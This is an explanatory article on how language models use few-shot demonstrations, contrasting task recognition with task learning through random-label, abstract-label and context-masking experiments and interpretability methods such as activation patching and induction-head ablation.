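# Task recognition and task learning inside language models given a few examples

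## What must a language model work out from a few examples in its prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. After training, a model can often do a task when its prompt contains a few worked examples, even though its weights no longer change. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term that also covers doing a task from instructions in the prompt.

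The name also has a looser use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, apply it to any improvement in next-word prediction as a text gets longer, which they measured by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th. The narrower use, a few examples of one specific task, became well known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A short prompt of that kind looks like this:

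> Review: The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I would gladly watch it again. Sentiment:

Each of the two completed lines is a demonstration, an input paired with its output. "Negative" and "positive" are the label words, and the unfinished third line is the query.

To continue with "positive", the model has to work out four things. The text after "Sentiment:" is a label from a fixed set of classes, so the task is classification and another sentence of film criticism would be out of place. The label must be either "positive" or "negative", so "good" or "four stars" would be wrong even though they express the same opinion. "Positive" goes with praise and "negative" with complaint. Finally, the third review is praise, which the model can tell only from the query itself. A model can get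 some of these right and others wrong. For example, it might always answer with one of the two permitted words but choose between them at random.

Suppose the model correctly answers "positive". This doesn't show where it got the mapping from reviews to labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that film reviews with sentiment labels are common in pretraining text. The model may have used the demonstrations only to identify a familiar task and then applied what it already knew (task recognition), or it may have learned the pairing of reviews and labels from the demonstrations (task learning). A model that merely repeated the last label in the prompt would also answer "positive", and one that picked between the two labels at random would be right half the time.

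Editing the prompt helps somewhat to tell these models apart. If the two label words are swapped, so that the complaint is labeled "positive" and the praise "negative", a model that relies on its pretraining will still label new praise "positive", while one that follows the demonstrations will label it "negative". A model that repeats the last label will also answer "negative", unless the order of the demonstrations is reversed too.

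A deeper difficulty is that two examples fit many rules. The first review is a full sentence and the second a fragment, so the rule "full sentences are negative, fragments are positive" fits both demonstrations but gives the wrong answer for the query. A model that instead uses the rule about praise and complaint is drawing on pretraining even as it learns the pairing. Pan and colleagues concede that their own distinction has a similar problem, since a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to concepts it acquired in pretraining, which one could regard as an advanced form of recognition. Researchers can't determine from outputs alone how a model reached its answer, so they have turned to the network's internal computation.

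### From the prompt to the next word

Almost all the models in this field are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark; the film prompt ends with the token ":". The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

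A layer adds to the hidden state and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^l + m_i^l$$

Here $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of the layer's *k*-th attention head and $m_i^l$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The formula leaves out a normalization step, which mostly rescales the vectors.

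An attention head copies information between positions. For the current token, it computes a weight for every position up to and including that token, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a weighted average of the hidden states at those positions, passed through a learned transformation. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about the reviews in the hidden state at the final ":" got there through them. Heads don't use later positions, so the hidden states of the demonstrations are the same whichever query follows.

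The last token of the film prompt is a colon, and its initial vector would be much the same in any other text. Attention heads then add information from other positions: that the preceding word was "Sentiment", that the current review is favorable, and that "negative" and "positive" followed the earlier colons. The MLPs transform the accumulated information. The order of these steps differs between models and has to be determined by experiment, but the colon's last hidden state, a single vector, must contain enough information to produce the answer.

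The model turns that vector into scores using unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the last hidden state (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With invented numbers, if "positive" scores 9, "negative" 7 and "great" 2, and everything else scores far lower, "positive" gets a probability of about 88 percent, "negative" about 12 percent and "great" less than a tenth of one percent. Both label words score far above the rest of the vocabulary, and "positive" also scores above "negative". A component of the model could contribute to either of these differences without contributing to the other.

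Because the last hidden state is a sum, researchers can also measure how much one head directly added to the score for "positive" by taking the inner product of the head's output and that word's unembedding vector. They call this direct logit attribution ("logit" is the technical name for a score). It doesn't measure how the head affected the score indirectly by changing what later layers compute.

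### Induction heads

Induction heads, a kind of attention head, come up in nearly every account of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues define them by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, the head attends to that B and raises B's score as the next token. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in pretraining.

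The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the position after it, so B's hidden state also records that A came before. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to B because B's hidden state contains this record. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information that a head could match.

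Yang and colleagues describe how, in a film-review prompt of this form, an induction head at the final colon attends to the words after the earlier colons, "negative" and "positive". Literal matching can bring up the permitted answers but has no obvious way to choose between them, since both followed a colon. To choose, a head would have to match something less literal, such as one favorable review with another. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models do match approximately in this way, and that they account for most in-context learning. They called their evidence preliminary, since it was causal for small models but largely correlational for large ones, and relied on the looser sense of in-context learning. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) likewise describes induction heads that match and copy related tokens as well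 as identical ones.

Later work has divided induction heads into types. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or expressions and work in parallel with those that copy single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Because "induction head" can refer to different operations, a claim about what such heads do for in-context learning depends on how the researchers identified them.

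### Four kinds of internal evidence

The easiest way to study a hidden state is to read it without changing it. The logit lens applies the unembedding vectors to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the network ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden state, such as whether the query is favorable. Both methods give correlational evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. For example, a probe might perfectly detect the praise in the third film review even though the model answers by repeating the last label.

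A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property being studied, or, if it is powerful enough, fit noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier. Attention patterns should be interpreted with the same caution. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalized models during training for showing the usual induction pattern, and some of the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one of these models, attention had shifted to positions one step away.

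In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the component was necessary, provided that removing another component of the same size does less harm. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) includes that control. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing an equal number of other heads made little difference.

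However, induction heads can be necessary without being solely responsible. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a narrower test on eight small open models, in which the researchers removed only the strongest induction head and measured how well the model completed copied sequences. Removing the head had a clear effect in three of the models and a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more.

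A small loss is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss "backup" heads that become active only when the usual ones fail. They cite one measurement in which the backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an ablation would show less than a third of the original component's contribution. Ablation also reveals little about what a component was for. In the film prompt, accuracy would fall whether the missing head carried the label words or the meaning of the query.

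Activation patching can separate such cases because it replaces an internal value with one from a different prompt instead of deleting it. For example, the experimenter can run the model on a second prompt, identical to the film example except that the third review reads "I would never watch it again", and save the hidden states. The experimenter then runs the original prompt and overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the score of "negative" rises and that of "positive" falls, the saved state carried the difference between the two reviews in a form that later layers use. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Changing the query tests for its meaning, swapping the labels of the demonstrations tests for the mapping, and replacing both label words with "good" and "bad" tests for the set of permitted answers.

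What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish putting a value from a working run into a spoiled one, which tests whether the value is enough to restore the behavior, from putting a spoiled value into a working run, which tests whether the original was needed. Suppose an answer requires two components, one that supplies the mapping and one that supplies the content of the query. Restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still spoiled, but spoiling either one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and spoiling one has no effect.

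For this reason, a null result deserves more caution than it sometimes gets. Even if the output doesn't change, the value may have been half of what the model needed, though *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the method for non-specialists, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. Findings can also depend on how success is measured and how the prompt is corrupted, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed in models of up to 6 billion parameters. A result may also not hold for prompts other than those tested.

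The remaining method is to insert a vector and see whether it is enough to produce a behavior. Researchers might average hidden states over many prompts with demonstrations, then add the result to the hidden state of a bare query or replace that state with it. If the model now classifies the review, the vector was enough, in that setting, to stand in for the examples. The evidence for task vectors is of this type. Barez and colleagues warn that such interventions can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, and that a vector that succeeds on one task or model may fail on another. With the film prompt, a vector could also pass the test just by making "positive" and "negative" more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, because a pretrained model may already be able to tell praise from complaint.

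## What separates recognizing a task from learning one, and how can the two be measured?

One explanation of in-context learning is that a model learns many tasks in pretraining and uses the demonstrations to infer which one the prompt calls for. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a nationality usually follows the person's name, and an occupation comes next. A model has to infer the concept from the words so far to predict such text well, and Xie and colleagues argue that it does the same with a prompt. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish" after the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie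 Curie was".

They write the model's prediction as

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

If the model's prior covers a finite number of tasks, the integral becomes a sum. The prediction is then an average of the predictions that fit each task, weighted by that task's probability given the prompt.

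### A worked example

Take a model that knows only two ways of labeling film reviews. Ordinary labeling calls praise "positive" and complaint "negative", and reversed labeling swaps the two words. Suppose that a correctly labeled demonstration has a probability of 0.8 under ordinary labeling and 0.2 under reversed labeling, and that both are equally likely before the model reads the prompt. After three such demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives ordinary labeling a weight of

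$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^3}{0.5\times 0.8^3+0.5\times 0.2^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.520}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.5}=\frac{64}{65}$$

or about 98.5 percent. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by four, so the weight was 4/5 after one demonstration and 16/17 after two. For a new favorable review, the model now gives "positive" a probability of 64/65 × 0.8 + 1/65 × 0.2, which is about 0.79. Without any demonstrations it would have given 0.5.

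We can add the earlier rule about full sentences and fragments and assume that it fits every demonstration perfectly, with a probability of 1. If its prior probability is a millionth of that of ordinary labeling, it gains on ordinary labeling by a factor of 1.25 per demonstration and overtakes it at the 62nd. If its prior is zero, its weight stays at zero after any number of demonstrations, because each update only multiplies it. The model therefore can't reach a rule outside its stock of known tasks by reweighting that stock. It would have to learn the rule by constructing the mapping from the examples in some other way.

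Xie and colleagues build the same limit into their proof. They assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining text and that the prior covers the whole family. They show that the model's top answer converges on the right one as demonstrations are added, provided that each demonstration supplies more evidence about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format takes away. The format is unnatural because it can go straight from one person's nationality to another person's name, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do. Longer demonstrations help because the words of the input are also evidence about the concept.

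A test of the theory used small networks trained on an artificial language with five concepts. Given 64 demonstrations from a familiar concept, a 4-layer transformer with 29 million parameters reached about 60 percent accuracy in one version of the language, and a 16-layer one reached 85 percent. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed in the 4-layer model. This agrees with the zero-prior argument, but a small network trained on five concepts is weak evidence about what a large language model can construct.

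Researchers dispute whether real language models do this arithmetic. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which follows from Bayesian inference. If the order of the data carries no information, adding data points sampled from a Bayesian model's own predictions shouldn't change those predictions on average. They found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it would in Bayesian learning. They regard the Bayesian hypothesis as falsified. Their result is evidence against the exact formula, but a model could still identify known tasks by weighing evidence more crudely.

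### The random-label test

If demonstrations mainly help a model find a task it already knows, wrong labels shouldn't do much harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing each demonstration's label with one picked at random from the permitted set. The study used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. The standard prompt had 16 demonstrations, and each model's answers were computed in two ways.

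Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes to the prompt did more damage. When the researchers kept the demonstrations' labels but replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, three of the four setups they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words cost a further 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the permitted set, at least when the model scored the labels directly. (When it instead scored the input given each label, this change made little difference.)

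Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned no new task from the prompt, if learning a task means capturing which input goes with which label. The models had already acquired that correspondence in pretraining, and the demonstrations supplied the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Min and colleagues also allowed for a broader sense of learning that includes adapting to those features. There were some large exceptions to their average results. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset.

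### Three versions of one prompt

Pan and colleagues built their definition of task recognition on this test. When a model uses recognition alone, they write,

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i,y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big)=p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^K,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, *x*<sub>test</sub> for the query and *y* for its label. On the left, the prediction depends on *K* demonstrations as input-label pairs, while on the right it depends on the inputs and labels as two separate collections. If the equation holds, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations does not change the prediction. Task learning is the ability to pick up a mapping that the model did not see in pretraining, which requires the pairing between inputs and labels.

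This definition of recognition is narrower than the Bayesian one. The model in the worked example knew both ordinary and reversed labeling and chose between them by checking which label went with which review. That is recognition in the Bayesian account, but it violates the equation. It also isn't learning in Pan and colleagues' sense, because neither mapping was new. The same problem can arise with real prompts. If the label words are "True" and "False", the task may be to say whether a review is favorable or whether it is unfavorable, and a model that knows both tasks can tell them apart only by which label is paired with which review.

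To measure the two abilities, the researchers ran each task in three settings. Applied to film reviews, they look like this:

| Review | GOLD | RANDOM | ABSTRACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat. | Sentiment: negative | Sentiment: positive | Label: 1 |
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | Sentiment: positive | Sentiment: positive | Label: 0 |
| Two hours I won't get back. | Sentiment: negative | Sentiment: negative | Label: 1 |
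| I would gladly watch it again. | Sentiment: | Sentiment: | Label: |
| *Correct answer* | *positive* | *positive* | *0* |

The GOLD setting uses an ordinary prompt, in which a model can use both recognition and learning. In the RANDOM setting, the researchers drew every label at random, so some labels may be correct by chance. They scored the model's answer against the true label and intended this setting to measure recognition alone.

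The researchers used ABSTRACT to measure learning. It replaces the label words with numbers, letters or symbols and removes wording such as "Sentiment:" that would name the task. They found that even these labels carry associations from pretraining, such as "0" with negative, so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. The model can therefore learn which symbol means praise only from the example pairs.

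Pan and colleagues used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and the logical relation between two sentences. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion), and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). They wrote three prompt templates for each type of task and gave the models up to 32 demonstrations.

RANDOM accuracy changed little with model size or number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model beat it by about 5. ABSTRACT accuracy rose with both size and number of demonstrations. Small models mostly did worse in ABSTRACT than in RANDOM and gained little from extra demonstrations, but the largest models, given 32 demonstrations, did much better in ABSTRACT than in RANDOM. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3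 and OPT models already did as well in ABSTRACT as in GOLD. The largest LLaMA model also improved but remained further behind its GOLD accuracy. The OPT results varied widely between prompt templates, possibly because those models had too little training.

The increase also depended on the task. GPT-3's ABSTRACT accuracy, which measures how well it learns arbitrary labels, rose much less with size on natural language inference datasets than on sentiment datasets. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder than telling praise from complaint. Pan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on natural wording and pretraining priors when a task is difficult.

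### Do random labels isolate recognition?

Pan and colleagues concluded from the flat RANDOM curve that recognition does not improve with scale. This assumes that random labels do not interfere with recognition, but they may. A model that learns from the pairs will learn something false from wrong ones, and may then misclassify a query it would otherwise have gotten right. If larger models are better both at using what they know and at following the labels in the prompt, the gain and the harm could cancel out and leave the curve flat. For the same reason, the gap between GOLD and RANDOM combines the benefit of right labels with the harm of wrong ones.

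High accuracy with random labels doesn't prove that a model makes no use of the pairs, either. The earlier model, which can apply ordinary or reversed labeling, could start with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of ordinary labeling. Each correct label multiplies those odds by four, and each wrong label divides them by four. Of 16 random labels, about eight will be right, so their effects roughly cancel. The model switches to reversed labeling only if four or fewer are right, which happens in about 4 percent of prompts. It would therefore lose less than 4 points of accuracy, within the range that Min and colleagues reported, even though it used every pair. With 64 demonstrations, chance imbalances are larger, and the model would switch in about 19 percent of prompts.

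These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. They tracked the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy, and increased the number of demonstrations up to each model's input limit. Where a model did better than guessing when given correct labels, random labels almost always reduced the log likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of its probability). For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average drop was 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. If these are natural logarithms, a drop of 0.51 means that the probability of the correct label was typically about 40 percent lower. Accuracy often changed much less, because a label can become much less probable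 and still be the model's top choice.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. The earlier experiments measured only performance on the final answers, used a fixed 16 demonstrations in the main comparison, included just one model above 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks on which performance may have been near chance. Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations in a smaller follow-up, and the loss from random labels stayed small, which weakens the second objection. The objection about model size has better support, since the largest LLaMA-2 model did worse with random labels on all nine of Kossen and colleagues' datasets.

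Recognition is still part of the explanation. The smaller Falcon models sometimes gave the correct label a higher probability as they saw more randomly labeled demonstrations. Those demonstrations contained no reliable mapping, so something else in them must have helped. Kossen and colleagues attribute the gain to recognition.

A separate problem is that RANDOM retains phrases such as "The sentiment is", which identify the task without any demonstrations. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) reports that the markers "English:" and "French:" were enough to make two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters translate, with no examples or instructions. A model could likewise score above chance in RANDOM from the template and the query alone. Measuring what it recognized from the demonstrations would require comparing RANDOM with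 the same template without demonstrations, but Pan and colleagues compare it with random guessing.

RANDOM keeps a helpful template but gives misleading labels, while ABSTRACT gives reliable labels but removes the template's clues about the task. When performance in ABSTRACT overtakes performance in RANDOM, the largest models are evidently learning a lot from the example pairs. But because the templates also differ, the crossover doesn't mark a model size at which task learning becomes stronger than task recognition.

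### Does ABSTRACT require a new mapping?

A model could not have learned from pretraining text that "0" means praise in one particular prompt. A model that does well in ABSTRACT must therefore use the pairs, which is enough to violate Pan and colleagues' equation. It is less clear how much the model has learned, because it may already be able to sort the reviews into praise and complaint and need only to find out which symbol goes with which class. With two classes there are two possible assignments, and a single demonstration can show which is correct. With six classes there are 720, but the model would still already know each class.

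Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found evidence for this kind of renaming in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2. Their prompts contained up to 12 demonstrations, with two classes of sentence and labels such as "foo" and "bar". In prompts with six demonstrations, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class, without changing its label, reduced the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect label by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class, matched for length, changed the ratio by only about 8 percent. The content of a demonstration therefore hardly affected the answer, apart from its class. Interventions inside the network also indicated that the models compared the query's class with the class of each demonstration and copied the label that matched.

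These results also suggest that the finding that only large models learn arbitrary labels is specific to older models. Pan and colleagues' small models, from 2023 and before, mostly failed to learn them. Gao and Gao found the same mechanism in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from one newer family. They used simple sentences and only two classes in their main experiments, so they did not replicate the 16-dataset comparison, but model size alone can't determine whether a model learns new labels.

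It is unclear whether such a lookup should count as learning. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. The Bayesian account has the same difficulty because it doesn't specify what a concept is. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses the term "skill recognition", accepts any hidden information that helps the model as a possible concept. A model might already know the general task "sort these texts by sentiment and use whatever names the prompt gives". In that case, "0 for praise" and "1 for praise" are two versions of a known task, each with some prior probability, and the demonstrations only select one of them. Xie and colleagues themselves suggested that a model might handle certain unseen concepts by recombining familiar parts.

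Asking what the model had to take from the demonstrations is more informative than calling every use of the pairs learning. That definition gives a clear test, but it doesn't distinguish choosing a name for a known class from constructing a rule the model never had. In ABSTRACT, the model may need to take only the names from the demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues devised a task that requires more. They collected private messages between two members of their team and asked LLaMA-2 models to identify who wrote each one. The messages could not have been in the pretraining data, and the models had no existing classes for how these two people write. After enough demonstrations, the models did significantly better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

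Even in the authorship task, the models presumably relied on features they already knew, such as tone, punctuation or favorite subjects. But they had to learn from the examples which features separated the two writers and which name belonged to which writer. Success on this task is therefore better evidence of learning than success with renamed sentiment labels. Flipped labels and ciphers test the distinction further by contradicting a familiar mapping or replacing it.

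### Different uses of "task recognition"

Later researchers have taken over the term with other meanings, usually because they wanted to measure something inside the network.

| Work | What the model has done when it has recognized the task | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Identified the task without using the pairing, and applied what it knew from pretraining | Accuracy with random labels |
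| Sia and colleagues | Taken in enough about the task that it no longer needs to attend to the examples or instructions | Performance after context masking from a chosen layer onwards |
| Yang and colleagues | Identified the set of possible label words, though not which one is right | How strongly an attention head's output points toward the label words' unembedding vectors |

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests a further variant, whether a label word brings up a word for the task, as "Berlin" might bring up "capital" after "Germany". On a set of film reviews, the label "negative" did not clearly bring up "sentiment". Models can classify such reviews well, so the lack of a task word is poor evidence that a model has failed to recognize the task in Pan and colleagues' sense.

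Yang and colleagues present their definition as Pan and colleagues' own, but it leaves out the step in which the model applies its prior knowledge. A model that guesses between the two permitted labels has fully recognized the task by Yang and colleagues' definition, yet it would do no better than chance in RANDOM. A model that picks the correct label word in RANDOM must have identified the possible answers, from the demonstrations or the template, so recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense includes label-space recognition. But a component that raises the scores of all the label words together can't by itself explain accuracy above chance. Larger models could also be better at identifying the possible answers even if accuracy in RANDOM stays flat as model size increases.

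"Task learning" also has different meanings. Yang and colleagues use it to mean choosing the correct label for the query, and they measure how far a head raises that label's score above the scores of the other labels. In an ordinary prompt, a head could do this with knowledge from pretraining, for example by detecting that "gladly" expresses approval and favoring "positive". Pan and colleagues would call that recognition. Evidence that a head does "task learning" therefore counts as task learning under Pan and colleagues' definition only if the labels in the prompt are new or contradict the model's prior.

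Sia and colleagues' measurement doesn't distinguish recognition from learning. Once a model can do without its examples, its remaining hidden states must contain whatever it needed from them, which could be the identity of a familiar task or a mapping it has just learned. They call this recognition because they tested translation and programming, which a model is unlikely to learn from the five examples they gave it. This assumption is reasonable, and it implies that a model has recognized translation, in something close to Pan and colleagues' sense, by the layer they find. The same layer may not apply to a task with arbitrary labels. It also has no direct counterpart in Yang and colleagues' terms, because a translation doesn't come from a small set of permitted words.

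Some later work keeps Pan and colleagues' original distinction. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, contrast the use of pretraining priors with learning from demonstrations, and find that the two abilities compete during pretraining. This does not imply that label-space recognition competes with either ability, because a model needs to know the possible answers whether it chooses among them from memory or from the examples.

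## At which layer does the model stop needing the examples?

Information from the demonstrations can reach the query only through attention heads. If an experimenter blocks attention to the demonstrations from the middle of the network onwards and the model still does the task, the information it needed must have arrived in the earlier layers. Sia and colleagues used this reasoning in 2024 to look for a task-recognition point, the layer after which blocking this attention no longer lowers performance.

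### How context masking works

An attention head gets its weights by applying the softmax function to a raw score for each position. To hide part of the prompt, Sia and colleagues add a term to each raw score before this conversion:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j+m(j,u),\qquad m(j,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if token } j \text{ is not in } u\\ -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ is in } u\end{cases}$$

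The head computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the hidden states of the current token *i* and an earlier token *j*. The set *u* contains the tokens to hide. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero, so the visible tokens share all the weight. If a head would have given 60 percent of its attention to the demonstrations, 30 percent to the words of the query and 10 percent to the final colon, then under the mask it gives 75 percent to the query and 25 percent to the colon.

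The researchers run the model normally up to a chosen layer, then apply the mask in that layer and every later one and score the output. They repeat this, starting the mask one layer later each time, until they have tried every layer. A mask that starts at the first layer hides the demonstrations completely, while one that covers only the last layer removes very little. This gives a curve of performance against the layer where the mask begins.

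Masking the demonstrations from layer 15 onward prevents the remaining tokens from attending to them in those layers. If the model still translates well, the hidden states of those tokens must already contain what it needed from the demonstrations. The later layers can therefore work without the demonstrations, though they may still use them in an ordinary run.

A failure is harder to interpret because the mask forces heads to attend elsewhere, which could spoil the output even if the information about the task had already arrived. The task-recognition point is therefore an upper limit on the layer by which that information arrives, and it may arrive sooner.

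The model stops needing the examples at a certain layer, not at a certain moment in time. It writes a translation one token at a time, and each new token passes through every layer. If a mask blocks attention to the examples from layer 15 onward, each new token can still attend to them in layers 1 to 14, so the model draws on them again for every token it writes.

### Translation and code

Sia and colleagues chose translation and code generation because it is easy to see whether a model has recognized either task, since the output has to be in another language or be a working program. For translation they used FLORES, a multilingual benchmark, mostly between English and French, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For code they used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and ran the generated programs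 to see whether they worked.

Each prompt in the main experiments had five demonstrations, and the researchers repeated every run with five random selections of demonstrations. They marked inputs and outputs with "Q:" and "A:", because a marker such as "French:" would have revealed the task. A demonstration might read "Q: The museum opens at nine. A: Le musée ouvre à neuf heures." Some prompts also began with an instruction to translate, which the researchers either left visible or hid along with the examples.

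In every model that did its task well, performance leveled off before the last layer:

| Model and release year | Task | Where performance levels off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (2021) | Translation | about layer 25 of 32 |
| BLOOM 3B (2022) | Translation | layers 15 to 20 of 30 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | Translation | about layer 18 of 32 into French, 14 into English |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Translation | about layer 16 of 32 into French, 13 into English |
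| StarCoder2 3B (2024) | Code | layer 19 of 30 |
| StarCoder2 7B (2024) | Code | layers 20 to 23 |

The Llama 2 figures come from a preprint of the study (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024), which covered only translation. The researchers read the plateaus off the curves without a numerical threshold, so a difference of one or two layers means little. For example, they put the Llama plateau at layers 13 to 15 in one passage and at 13 and 16 in another.

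GPT-Neo needs the examples for more than three-quarters of its depth, while Llama 3.1 needs them for half or less. Sia and colleagues doubt that size or architecture causes the difference, since BLOOM is about as big as GPT-Neo but behaves more like Llama. They suspect the training data, but did not test this. GPT-Neo's data was about 98 percent English, while BLOOM's developers included 46 languages.

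When the mask starts at an early layer, the model scores close to zero. In the middle layers, starting the mask just one layer later raises the score steeply, and these few layers account for more than 80 percent of the model's best performance. Llama 3.1, for example, goes from almost no correct translation to nearly its full score within a few layers. After that, the score stays flat.

The curve could look the same whether the model recognizes the task suddenly or gradually. Without any sign of the task, a model given an English sentence tends to continue in English. Even if evidence for French builds up steadily from layer to layer, the output will switch to French only once that evidence outweighs this tendency.

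The same reasoning may explain why translation into English reaches its plateau at an earlier layer than translation out of English. Sia and colleagues connect this to the dominance of English in the training data. A model that tends to write English may need less from the examples to start doing so. The plateau would then depend on both the strength of this tendency and when the model identifies the task.

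The older models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, scored almost zero when given an instruction and no examples. Yet when the researchers hid only the examples, the two models reached full performance with masking from an earlier layer than when the instruction was hidden too. A few layers of processing the examples apparently let them use an instruction that was useless by itself. A version of Llama 3.1 trained further to follow instructions had about the same plateau as the original, but it did better with early masks if the instruction stayed visible.

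### Masking the query

A model might also succeed under the mask because it has already computed its answer. In the film-review prompt, the hidden state at the final colon could by then contain "positive" and nothing about the task of sorting reviews. The researchers needed to show that the model was still computing its answer at the plateau, so they also masked the query.

In the preprint, Sia and colleagues hid everything except the text the model had generated so far, starting the mask at different layers. GPT-Neo and Llama 2 never got close to their normal scores, however late the layer at which the mask started. When the researchers hid only the examples and instructions, scores began to improve once the mask started at about layer 10, and they returned to normal at a much earlier layer than in the control.

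Llama 3.1 eventually stopped needing the query, but only near the end of the network. Its score began to rise much later than when only the examples were hidden, climbed more slowly, and often leveled off just a few layers before the last. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and StarCoder2 showed much less of this effect.

Over a range of layers, the model can therefore translate without the examples but still needs the source sentence. This is the best evidence in the study that the remaining hidden states carry information about the task at the plateau, since the model would not need the source sentence if it had already finished the answer. A masking experiment on one-word labels would need the same control, because a model can complete a one-word answer much sooner than a translation.

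### The number of examples and the cost of processing them

Sia and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations given to GPT-Neo and BLOOM for English-to-French translation. Performance differed somewhat with the number of demonstrations when the mask began in the middle layers, but it plateaued at the same layer. They did not report this test for the Llama models.

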